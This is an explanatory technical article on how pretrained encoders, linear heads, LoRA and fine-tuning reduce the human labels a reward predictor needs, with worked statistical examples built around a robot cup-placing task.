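# How Pretrained Representations Reduce the Labels a Reward Predictor Needs

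## Predicting reward from a few labeled episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a chatbot changes its behavior to obtain more reward, a number that rates how well it did. The rules of chess supply the reward, but for most tasks a person has to judge the result, because no sensor registers whether a robot folded a towel neatly or whether an answer helped the person who asked. A reward predictor, or reward model, is a function trained to predict those judgments. It takes in an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, and returns a score. Training a reward predictor from scratch takes a great many human judgments, so builders usually start from a pretrained model, a network that has already learned from text, images, video or unlabeled experience, and use the judgments to adapt it.

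A robot arm might record 1,000 episodes in which it tries to put a cup on a shelf, and an expert might judge 40 of them. A predictor must learn from those 40 and score the other 960, so that engineers can train a policy (the rule that turns camera images into the next movement) on all 1,000 episodes.

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues describe this procedure for a simulated arm. They infer a reward function from a small amount of supervision and use it to predict a reward for every moment of every episode in the log. Then they apply offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed log without new attempts by the robot.

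By default, that last step treats the predictor's guesses as correct. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) subtracts from each predicted reward a margin that grows with the model's uncertainty, so that a policy gains little by steering toward situations unlike any the expert judged. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds such a margin instead. Its agent can still explore, so it soon finds out whether a situation deserved its high score.

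### Where the problem comes from

The general problem is called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only some episodes but is judged on how well it does on all of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to Paul Christiano, who introduced it in 2016. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalized a robot version, in which a reward function is available in a small set of settings and the policy has to succeed in a larger set without one. Training on only the 40 labeled episodes would waste the other 960, which show how the arm and the cup move even without reward labels.

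The term has mostly fallen out of use, but the arrangement is still used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models a standard part of building chatbots. In RLHF, people judge some of a model's outputs, and a reward model learns from those judgments and then scores many outputs that nobody has read. Zhang and colleagues describe the same imbalance in drug discovery, where generative models propose large sets of candidate molecules and each one needs an expensive simulation or experiment.

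Expert labels are scarce mostly because they take time. If an expert needs three minutes to watch and judge an episode, 40 episodes take two hours and 1,000 take fifty. Judging each timestep separately takes far longer. Episodes in the simulated-arm work ran for up to 400 timesteps, so labeling every timestep in 1,000 episodes could require 400,000 judgments. A single label for the whole episode takes less time, but it doesn't show when the success occurred.

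*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) argued that people could not supply the reward directly to systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. Contractors compared clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer. This works when a layperson can see at a glance which clip is better, but less well when the judgment requires an engineer or a surgeon, or a view of the whole attempt.

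### What the expert can record

The simplest label records success or failure, such as whether the cup is on the shelf. The predictor outputs a probability of success, and training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the expert's label. These labels are quick to give and have a fixed meaning, but they don't distinguish a near miss from a smashed cup.

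A rating carries more detail, since the expert can give one episode a 3 and another an 8. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that feedback on a single episode isn't grounded in other episodes, so the person has to keep the scale consistent. One way to help is to tie the rating to a checklist. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, divides each task into phases and each phase into a fixed list of steps. The progress score is the share of steps completed in each phase, averaged over phases. If a task has two phases and the arm has done both steps of the first and one of the four steps in the second, its progress is (1 + 0.25) / 2, or about 0.63. A predictor can learn such numbers by ordinary regression, which minimizes the squared error.

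The expert can also watch two episodes and choose the better one. People find comparisons easier to give than ratings, and they don't have to keep a scale in mind. But each answer gives at most one bit of information. Forty episodes form 780 possible pairs, and ranking all 40 takes at least 160 comparisons in the worst case, even if the expert never makes a mistake. Label counts from studies that use comparisons are therefore not directly comparable to counts from studies that judge episodes individually.

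### From comparisons to scores

A comparison gives an ordering, and the predictor has to produce a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that a person prefers episode A to episode B depends on the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely. The loss for one comparison is

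loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the predictor gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the expert prefers A is σ(1), about 0.73. If the expert does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the expert prefers B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Equal scores would have given a loss of 0.69 either way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the strength of the correction as one minus the probability assigned to the expert's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Most of the correction during training therefore comes from pairs that the predictor orders wrongly or cannot tell apart.

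The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would have produced the same loss. A predictor trained only on comparisons can therefore rank the robot's 960 episodes, but it cannot be used to determine which of them succeeded. Someone has to set the zero point with a few success-or-failure labels or by some other means.

Human judges are also sometimes unsure or mistaken. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which they treated as half a vote for each, and dropped pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people sometimes make careless mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. For robot clips, they defined a clip's score as the sum of the scores of its moments, so judgments of whole clips can train a function that scores single moments.

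### How a pretrained model enters

Most reward predictors have two parts. The encoder, or backbone, is the pretrained network that turns an episode into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The head is a small function that turns the feature vector into a score. For a language model, the standard approach is to replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear map. The score is then w·h + b, where h is the feature vector and training finds the weights w and the constant b. If the encoder produces 2,048 features, the head has 2,049 parameters.

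Builders can freeze the encoder and train only the head. *OR Else* (2026), for example, keeps a language model of about one billion weights fixed and trains a two-layer head of about one million. This approach takes little compute. For the robot, one pass over the log yields 1,000 feature vectors, and an engineer can then refit a linear head in moments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. With a linear head, the difference between two scores is w·(h(A) − h(B)), so the Bradley-Terry problem reduces to finding a direction in feature space along which the preferred episodes lie further out.

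Full fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point. *CRISP* (2026) adds a randomly initialized linear head to language models of 0.6 and 4 billion weights and trains the head and model together. The encoder can then learn features it lacked, such as the tilt of the cup at the moment of release, but it can also overfit by adjusting billions of weights to match chance details of 40 examples.

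Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, sits between the two. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA to it, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. The layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. The narrow dimension is the rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has 65,536, or 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. Afterwards, the engineer can add BA into W and run the network at its original speed.

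Actual systems combine these treatments. Zhao and colleagues start from a model that takes images and text as input, freeze the part that processes images, train rank-16 LoRA corrections in the part that processes language, and add new heads to predict progress, success and failure type. The learning rate for the heads is five times that for the LoRA corrections, which makes sense because the heads are trained from scratch.

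A builder can also do without a new head by showing a language model two responses, asking which is better, and using the probability it gives to the answer "A" as the score. *GRAM* (2025) contrasts this generative reward model, whose score runs from 0 to 1, with the scoring function described above. For the cup task, the builder would show a vision-language model the recording and ask whether the cup ended up on the shelf. This needs no target labels (the expert judgments collected for the task at hand), so the 40 verdicts can be used to check the answers or as examples in the prompt.

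The pretrained model may also introduce inherited errors in each of these ways. These are systematic mistakes in the predicted reward that do not come from the expert's labels.

### What counts as saving labels

Label efficiency is commonly measured either by a predictor's error after training on a fixed number of labels or by the number of labels it needs to reach an acceptable error. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, relate the two by plotting error on new data against the number of training labels, so that both can be read from one curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 labels give 85% accuracy with a pretrained encoder and 70% without, and that the predictor without pretraining needs 200 labels to reach 85%. Pretraining then raises accuracy at 40 labels by 15 percentage points and reduces the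 labels needed for 85% accuracy by a factor of five.

Which encoder is better can depend on the number of labels, so a comparison at 40 labels can pick the wrong encoder for someone who will collect 400. Whitney and colleagues construct a case in which the true label is the parity of certain input bits (whether an odd or even number of them are 1). One encoder outputs the right answer but flips it at random some of the time, for example 10% of the time. Another passes on the raw bits. With 100 bits and 40 labels, the first gives 90% accuracy and the second does no better than chance. With several hundred labels, the second gives perfect accuracy, because there are enough labels to find the relevant bits by solving linear equations, while the first is still at 90%.

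A small label set also makes a predictor's accuracy hard to measure. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of their comparisons, about 37%, to tune each predictor. Holding out the same share of 40 judged episodes leaves 25 for training and 15 for checking. If a predictor is right 80% of the time, its accuracy measured on 15 episodes has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Labels used to choose settings also count toward the total, so a study that trains on 40 labels and chooses its settings with another 1,000 has used 1,040.

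The number of labels a reward predictor needs also depends on whether labels used in pretraining count. Sometimes pretraining uses hardly any. *Large Reward Models* (2026) takes robot and human video from 24 sources and treats later frames as closer to completion than earlier ones, which requires no manual reward labels. Somebody still had to perform or select the successful or demonstrative episodes it uses. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, train on part of a set of 29,500 annotated robot episodes, whose success labels come from a simulator and whose finer annotations come largely from an AI model with human review. If a builder adapted the resulting predictor to the cup task with 40 expert verdicts, the total could be reported as 40 labels or many thousands.

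The robot's owner needs only 40 new labels, because the pretraining labels already exist. A measure of total labeling work should also include the pretraining labels, divided among all the tasks that benefit from them. Dividing the 29,500 annotated episodes among the 50 tasks in the pretraining set gives 590 per task. Both figures are legitimate, but a comparison has to state which one it uses. Any pretraining labels for the task on which the predictor is later tested count as target labels.

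A reward predictor needs testing on more than its accuracy on held-out episodes, because people will use its scores to select behavior. In best-of-N selection, a system draws N candidates, such as N answers to a question, and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. A larger N selects more strongly for both what the expert wanted and whatever the predictor overrates. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, departs from another, q. It is the average of log p − log q over draws from p, and it is zero when the two agree. Researchers can take the trained policy as p and the original policy as q to measure how far they have optimized the predicted reward, including into overoptimization, where optimizing further lowers the true reward.

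## Theory of how a fixed representation reduces the labels needed

When an engineer freezes the encoder, the expert's labels are needed only to fit the head. A linear head on ten informative features has ten unknown weights, while a predictor that starts from pixels may have millions. For linear heads, statistical theory gives an estimate of how many labels this saves, and it also identifies an error that more labels cannot remove.

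### The cost of fitting a linear head

Suppose the encoder gives each episode k features, one of which always equals 1 so that its weight can serve as the constant b. Suppose also that the expert's label for episode i is

y_i = w·h_i + e_i

where h_i is the feature vector, w is the true head and e_i is noise with mean zero and variance s². The noise stands for inconsistency in the expert's judgment and is independent from one episode to the next. The engineer has n labels and chooses the weights that minimize the squared error on them.

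A geometric argument gives the size of the resulting error. Treat the n labels as one point in n-dimensional space. A head with k weights can only produce points on a k-dimensional flat surface inside that space, and least squares moves the labels to the nearest point on the surface. The true scores already lie there, so only the part of the noise that runs along the surface enters the predictions. The noise has an expected squared length of s² in each of n perpendicular directions, and k of those directions run along the surface. On average, then, the squared errors of the n predictions add up to s²k. Dividing by n gives the excess squared error, meaning the error beyond that of the true head:

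excess squared error ≈ s²k / n

A success label is either 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the expert is equally likely to give either label. With s² = 0.25, k = 10 and n = 50, the excess error is 0.25 × 10 / 50 = 0.05. The square root of 0.05 is about 0.22, so the predicted probability of success is typically off by about 22 percentage points. Reducing this to about 11 percentage points would take 200 labels.

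The formula is exact for the labeled episodes, but the error on new episodes is somewhat larger. If the features follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the error on new episodes is s²k / (n − k − 1), or 0.064 in this example. With 12 labels it would be 2.5, which would make the predictor useless for a number between 0 and 1. The simple formula is close to the error on new episodes only when there are many more labels than features.

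Fifty labels cannot determine a head on 1,000 raw features, such as pixel brightnesses, because they give only 50 equations in 1,000 unknowns. Infinitely many heads fit all the labels exactly but make different predictions for the unlabeled episodes. According to the formula, the error falls to 0.05 only at 5,000 labels. Replacing the 1,000 raw features with 10 useful ones therefore cuts the labels needed by a factor of 100, the ratio of the two feature counts.

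All of this assumes that the ten features contain what the expert cares about. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) separates estimation error, which comes from having few labels, from approximation error, which remains even with infinitely many labels. Approximation error is the average squared gap between the best possible predictor and the best linear head on the given features. If the expert cares whether the cup is cracked but the features don't capture it, no number of labels will enable the head to account for cracks.

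More labels do not reduce the approximation error, which is one reason the better encoder can change with the number of labels. Suppose one encoder has 10 features and an approximation error of 0.03, and another has 20 features and an approximation error of 0.01. With 50 labels, their total errors are about 0.08 and 0.11, so the encoder with 10 features is better. With 125 labels, both total errors are 0.05. With 500 labels, the encoder with 20 features is better, with a total error of 0.02 compared to 0.035.

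The noise term includes only disagreement that averages out. If an expert consistently favors fast movements, that habit is part of the labels' average, so the head will learn it.

### Learning the features from other tasks

So far, the ten useful features have been a given. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyze how much data from other tasks it takes to find them. They consider T source tasks with n₁ labels each. In every task the expected label is a linear function of the same k features, but each task has its own head. The learner fits the shared encoder and the T heads together, then freezes the encoder and fits a new head to n₂ labels from the target task. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess error on the target task is at most

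s² × [C(Φ) / (n₁T) + k / n₂]

The term k/n₂ is the error from fitting the head, as before, and C(Φ)/(n₁T) is the error from finding the encoder. Φ is the set of encoders that pretraining could have chosen, and C(Φ) measures how flexible that set is by how closely its encoders can match pure noise on the source data. For a linear encoder that turns d raw inputs into k features, C(Φ) is about dk, the number of weights in the encoder. Without the source tasks, the sum in brackets would be d/n₂.

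For example, a problem might have 1,000 raw input dimensions, 10 features, and 100 source tasks with 5,000 labels each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, finding the encoder adds 0.25 × 10,000 / 500,000 = 0.005 to the error, and fitting the head to 50 target labels adds 0.05. Doubling the 500,000 source labels would lower the total from 0.055 to 0.0525, while doubling the 50 target labels would lower it to 0.03.

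Earlier analyses assumed only that tasks are random draws from some distribution. Their bounds fell as the number of tasks grew, but not as each task got more data. Du and colleagues assume more about how the tasks relate, and their bounds fall as the total number of labels, n₁T, grows. For linear encoders, they require the source inputs to vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary, and learning the encoder takes more source labels as this coverage gets thinner. Their theorem for general encoders requires all tasks to draw inputs from the same distribution. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that did other jobs at the same bench before it moved cups, but it fits poorly when an encoder trained on internet video has to judge a gripper seen through a wrist camera.

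Actual encoders also have far more than ten features. A language model with about one billion weights may produce 2,048, which would make k/n₂ large even with several hundred labels. But Du and colleagues show that pretraining can help without reducing the number of features, by scaling them according to how useful they were on the source tasks. If the engineer then limits the size of the head's weights, the head can easily use features with a large scale but can make little use of those with a small scale. The engineer then needs labels mostly to set the weights on the features that mattered on the source tasks. This bound shrinks as 1/√n₂, more slowly than k/n₂, and it assumes that the target task uses similar features to the source tasks.

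The source tasks must also differ enough from one another. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, study the linear case and prove a bound of about dk²/N + k/n₂, where N is the total number of source labels and the noise variance is 1. They point out that if the heads of the source tasks use only k − 1 of the k features, the source data contain no information about the remaining one, which could be any direction in the unused part of the input space. For example, if every source task scored where an object ended up and none penalized spilling, those scores would not train an encoder to represent spills, even with more labels on the same tasks.

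Tripuraneni and colleagues also work out when imperfect features do harm. Let δ be the sine of the largest angle between the learned feature space and the true one, so δ = 0 means perfect recovery. The error on the target task is then about δ² + k/n₂, and more target labels cannot reduce the δ² term while the encoder stays frozen. Ordinary regression on the raw inputs has an error of about d/n₂, which keeps shrinking as labels are added. If δ² is 0.04 and d is 1,000, regression on the raw inputs matches the frozen encoder at around 25,000 labels. Even fairly inaccurate features are therefore useful to a builder with 50 labels, but with 100,000 labels the same frozen encoder could do worse than regression on the raw inputs.

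### From ratings to comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extend this analysis to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their encoder is a fixed, pretrained language model without its last layer, and they assume that the true reward is linear in its d features. Standard training on n comparisons then has a squared error of about d/n, the same rate as for ratings.

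However, the constant in front can be much larger. It grows exponentially with the range of the scores, because a comparison between very unequal episodes reveals little about the size of the gap. An expert prefers the better episode 99.3% of the time if the gap is 5 and 99.995% if it is 10, and a few dozen answers are too few to distinguish these rates.

The guarantee also covers only some directions in feature space. Zhu and colleagues measure the error along the feature differences between the episodes that the expert compared. The differences among 40 episodes span at most 39 independent directions, so at least 2,009 directions in a 2,048-feature space would remain undetermined even if the expert judged every pair many times.

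This matters when a policy optimizes the predicted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible actions in which the standard estimate leads to a bad choice. In terms of the cup task, let one feature record whether the robot cracks the cup, with a true weight of −1, and another whether it centers the cup on the shelf, with a true weight of 0.1. The outcomes and their true rewards are:

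| Outcome | Cracked | Centered | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

The expert compares A with B in all but one of the n comparisons, and B with C in the remaining one. The comparisons of A with B determine the value of centering but contain no information about cracking, since the cup is cracked in both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expert chooses the cracked cup over C with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If the expert does, the fitted model gives cracking a positive weight, and a policy that maximizes the predicted reward cracks the cup, which makes its true reward at least 1 lower than it could have been. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, because the extra comparisons are all between A and B. The predictor would still look accurate on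 held-out comparisons from the same source, since nearly all of them would also be between A and B.

They address this by optimizing a pessimistic estimate, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty, as Zhang and colleagues' reward labeling does. The margin is large for behavior whose features lie in directions that the comparisons barely cover. A and B then lose their advantage, and the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This works only if the comparisons cover the features of the best behavior well, but they need not cover everything else. Zhu and colleagues see a similar justification for the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its original behavior during reinforcement learning, since the reward model's data come from behavior close to the original.

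With a frozen encoder, an engineer can check coverage before the expert answers anything, because coverage depends on the features, not the answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover least. In the cup example, that would mean comparing B and C more often.

If only a few features matter, the number of comparisons needed can fall further. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only k of the d weights in the head are nonzero, but do not assume that we know which ones. The best achievable error is then about (k/n) log(d/k) instead of d/n. The logarithm appears because the relevant features have to be found. With 2,048 features of which 100 matter, k log(d/k) is about 302, so the number of comparisons needed falls by a factor of nearly seven.

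Reaching that rate exactly would require trying every set of k features, which is not feasible. Yao and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. In general, this method guarantees only a slower rate, √((k/n) log d). It comes close to the best rate if the features are not near-copies of one another, but there is no reason to assume this of a language model's features.

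Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on a frozen Llama model with 2,048 features, using human comparisons of chatbot responses. It raised accuracy by at least 3% over the same head without the penalty. The fitted head used about 92 features (4.5%) with 800 comparisons and about 154 (7.5%) with 3,200. They halved the penalty between the two sample sizes, which lets more features in, so these counts do not show how many features the true reward depends on. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that a small part of the encoder's output holds much of the information about people's preferences. When they trained the whole network, the penalty raised accuracy by only 0.9%.

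### Why pretraining without reward labels could produce such features

Du et al. and Tripuraneni et al. assume source tasks with labels. Most encoders instead learn by self-supervision, predicting targets taken from the data itself, such as the next word of a text or a hidden part of an image. It isn't obvious that self-supervision should produce features in which a reward is linear.

Lee and colleagues explain how it can happen when a model predicts one part of the data from another. Suppose a network sees the early frames of each cup episode and learns to predict the last frame by minimizing squared error. Suppose also that the only connection between the early frames and the last one is whether the attempt succeeds. Let S be the average last frame after a success, F the average last frame after a failure, and p the probability of success given the early frames. The best prediction is then

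pS + (1 − p)F = F + p(S − F)

As p goes from 0 to 1, the prediction moves along a straight line from F to S. A linear head can therefore recover p, the probability of success, even if it is a very complicated function of the early frames. The network has learned to estimate this probability without any labels, because it could not predict the last frame well otherwise. Lee and colleagues show that with k possible outcomes instead of two, the approximation error is zero and the estimation error is about s²k/n, as in the basic formula.

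The average last frames must also differ between outcomes. If the shelf is out of the camera's view, S and F are the same and the features contain no information about success. The assumption that only the outcome connects the two parts is a larger difficulty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely holds in practice. In a real video, the early and late frames also share the lighting, the table and the color of the cup. Their main theorem allows for such hidden variables and for some remaining dependence, with an error that grows in proportion to that dependence. The features then encode the lighting as well as the outcome, and the predictor needs the expert's labels to distinguish the two.

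Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, observe that many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. To judge whether a film review is positive, one can append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word. This comparison is a linear function of the next-word probabilities. They call a task natural if some linear function of the true next-word probabilities solves it with small error, and they find that the probabilities of a small set of words are enough for standard tests of sentiment and news topic. They then prove that if a language model's prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, features derived from its predictions solve natural tasks with an additional error of order √ε. Cutting the gap to the best possible loss by a factor of four halves the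 bound on this additional error.

A reward is natural in this sense if the words people would write after an episode reveal the expert's verdict. This is plausible for politeness or obvious helpfulness, but less so for a subtle mistake in a long proof. A perfect language model predicts what people would write, so if most writers would overlook the mistake and continue with praise, its next-word probabilities might barely differ between correct and flawed proofs. Features deeper in the network could separate them better, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

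Contrastive learning, a common way to train image encoders, gives similar features to an image and an altered copy of it, such as a crop, and pushes the features of unrelated images apart. *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations* (Parulekar, Collins and colleagues, 2023) analyzes why training with the InfoNCE loss, the usual contrastive objective, should also bring together different images of the same kind of thing, such as two different dogs. The analysis covers encoders with binary features. Its key assumption is that the encoder's capacity is too limited for any available feature to split a cluster of similar images without also separating some image from its own altered copy. Training penalizes such separations, and under further conditions the learned encoder gives every image in a cluster the same features. This guarantee does not extend to encoders flexible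 enough to separate any images.

The alterations also determine what the encoder discards. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a simplified linear network trained only to pull altered copies together. It shows that the network keeps features that stay the same under the alterations and drops those that vary strongly. The cutoff depends on weight decay, the setting that shrinks weights during training. This reduces the labels needed for tasks that depend on the surviving features. But if pretraining randomly changes the colors of its images, the network learns to drop color, so a frozen encoder no longer represents the information needed when an expert wants only red cups on the shelf.

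### Whether rewards are linear in pretrained features

An encoder may keep all the relevant information in a form that a linear head cannot use. Suppose a robot has to put red cups on the left shelf and blue cups on the right. The encoder has two features, one for color (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for side (+1 for left, −1 for right), and all four combinations are equally common. An episode succeeds exactly when the two features have the same sign. Each feature averages zero over both the successes and the failures, so the best linear head predicts 0.5 for every episode. Its squared error is 0.25, the same as it would be without the features.

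Adding the product of color and side as a third feature makes the reward exactly linear. Reward prediction therefore depends on whether pretraining has already computed such combinations. Many rewards need them, because success usually means that the result matches the instruction, just as a good answer has to match its question. An image encoder that never sees the instruction cannot compute this match. A language model that reads the question before the answer has the information to do so, and predicting the next word often requires it. The guarantee from Parulekar and colleagues has the same limitation. It covers any division of the clusters into two classes, but it relies on a head with a hidden layer, which has more weights to fit and so needs more labels.

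Other departures from linearity do less harm. Suppose success requires the cup to be both upright and on the shelf, and that each happens half the time independently of the other. The best linear head gives a score of 0.75 when both conditions hold, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. No linear head can get its mean squared error below about 0.06, but a threshold of 0.5 on these scores still separates successes from failures perfectly. However, a policy trained on the raw scores would be rewarded for near misses that the expert counts as failures.

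A builder with few labels will struggle to tell whether the floor is high. One can find the floor by training on more and more labels until the error on held-out episodes levels off. But with 40 labels, ten features and noise of 0.25, the estimation error is about 0.06, as large as the floor in the last example, so the builder could not tell from the measured error which of the two was responsible.

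If the reward is far from linear in the frozen features, training the encoder as well could lower the error floor, but the guarantees for linear rewards would no longer apply. Zhu and colleagues also analyze rewards that depend nonlinearly on the trained weights, as in full fine-tuning. Their bound for this case has an extra term that grows with the curvature of the reward function and does not shrink with more comparisons. They left open how to remove this term.

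## Theory of fine-tuning and of larger pretrained models

When a builder trains the encoder and the head together, many settings of the weights fit the labels exactly. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimize the same loss and differ only in their starting weights. A theory of fine-tuning therefore has to follow the path gradient descent takes from the pretrained weights.

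### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues analyze this path for a linear encoder and show that fine-tuning can do worse than a frozen encoder on episodes unlike the labeled ones, even when the pretrained features are perfect.

Suppose the expert's reward for a cup episode is p + g, where p measures how well the robot placed the cup and g measures how gently it put the cup down, both relative to a typical episode. The encoder has one feature, h = b₁p + b₂g, and pretraining has given it the ideal weights, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies h by a number v. The robot moved at the same typical speed in every labeled episode, so g is 0 in all of them and the labels depend only on p.

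With the encoder frozen, only v = 1 fits the labels, so the score is p + g, which is also correct for gentler and rougher episodes.

Fine-tuning adjusts v, b₁ and b₂ together. The gradient for each encoder weight is proportional to the prediction error, to v, and to the input it multiplies. For b₂ that input is g, which is always zero in training, so b₂ stays at 1, while b₁ changes along with v. If b₁ and v have the same learning rate and the steps are very small, gradient descent keeps b₁² − v² constant. If v starts at zero, the constant is 1, and training ends when vb₁ = 1, at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The final score is p + 0.79g, which fits every label but gives gentleness 21% too little weight.

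A random starting head can do more harm. If v starts at −2, b₁ falls below zero and training ends at b₁ ≈ −0.55 and v ≈ −1.82. Their product is 1, so the predictor again fits every label, but the score is p − 1.82g. A policy trained on this score would learn to slam the cup down. Stopping early would not help, because v never reaches 1 in either run.

The same thing happens with many inputs. Gradient descent changes the features only along directions in which the labeled episodes vary. The head adapts to the changed features, then gives wrong scores to episodes that differ in other directions. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error that holds throughout training. They assume a linear encoder with nearly ideal features, noise-free labels, a head that starts at random or at zero, and new episodes that vary in every input direction. They also assume that the number of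 input directions in which the labeled episodes don't vary is larger than the number of features.

Forty labeled videos meet the last condition, since each has many thousands of pixels. But real encoders are not linear, and builders rarely know whether their features are close to ideal. The theorem that favors freezing also requires the labeled episodes to vary in more directions than there are features, which forty episodes cannot do for an encoder with 2,048 features. A head trained on frozen features could therefore also predict poorly on new episodes. On episodes similar to the labeled ones, the theory favors fine-tuning whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because fine-tuning can correct them.

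Image classifiers showed both effects. Kumar and colleagues found that on images like the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and a frozen encoder 82.9%. On ten sets of shifted images, such as photographs shown to a classifier trained on sketches, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the frozen encoder 66.2%. The mechanism was less clear-cut than in the linear theory, which predicts no movement in directions the training data did not explore. In one test, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images 89% as far as those of images like the training images. The training sets also had at least 20,000 images, far more than 40 labels. For reward models, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) found the predicted disadvantage of fine-tuning on one of two shifted test sets after training on 8,000 comparisons.

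### Fitting the head first

The distortion arises because the encoder changes while the head is still wrong. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the head on frozen features first and then fine-tuning everything. In the cup example, the first step gives v = 1 and leaves no prediction error on any labeled episode, so the second step changes nothing and the score remains p + g. With imperfect features, fine-tuning still has some error to correct, but the features should move less because the error is smaller.

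This method averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones, better than either alternative. The proof covers only the case where the features are perfect, and a frozen encoder would have been enough in that case.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the analysis to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the loss used for both success labels and Bradley-Terry comparisons. It assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs are roughly linear in them. Under this assumption, fitting the head first also helps by making the head's weights larger. Doubling the head's weights doubles how far a training step moves the features and quadruples the resulting change in the scores, so correcting a given error takes half as much movement in the features. The larger head also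 makes the predicted probabilities too extreme, but dividing all scores by a suitable constant can correct this without changing the ranking of episodes.

With few labels, training the head before fine-tuning the encoder may give nearly the same result as keeping the encoder frozen. A linear head on 2,048 features can usually fit 40 labels exactly, after which the encoder receives almost no gradient. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) recommends stopping the head's initial training before it converges, so that the features can still adapt.

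The method can also fail when there are plenty of labels. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that learned useful features in pretraining but lacks one that the target task needs. A head fitted to the old features gives them the wrong weights to make up for the missing one. Fine-tuning then has to readjust those weights, and distorts the old features in the process. In a simulation with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 labels, fitting the head first caused about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning.

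Boursier and Flammarion's solution is to give the head a much higher learning rate than the encoder throughout training. The head then adapts almost at once to any change in the features, so the old features barely move. The robot predictor of Zhao and colleagues uses a mild version of this, with heads that learn faster than its LoRA corrections. Boursier and Flammarion prove that if the head learns infinitely faster than the encoder, the network can learn the missing feature from a number of labels proportional to the input dimension d, however large k is. Learning all the features from scratch would take on the order of kd labels.

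Even so, 40 labels would probably be too few for an input with hundreds of dimensions. The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs, noise-free labels, perpendicular features, d at least of order k², and pretraining that found the old features exactly. Human judgments are noisy, so at least the assumption of noise-free labels fails for reward models.

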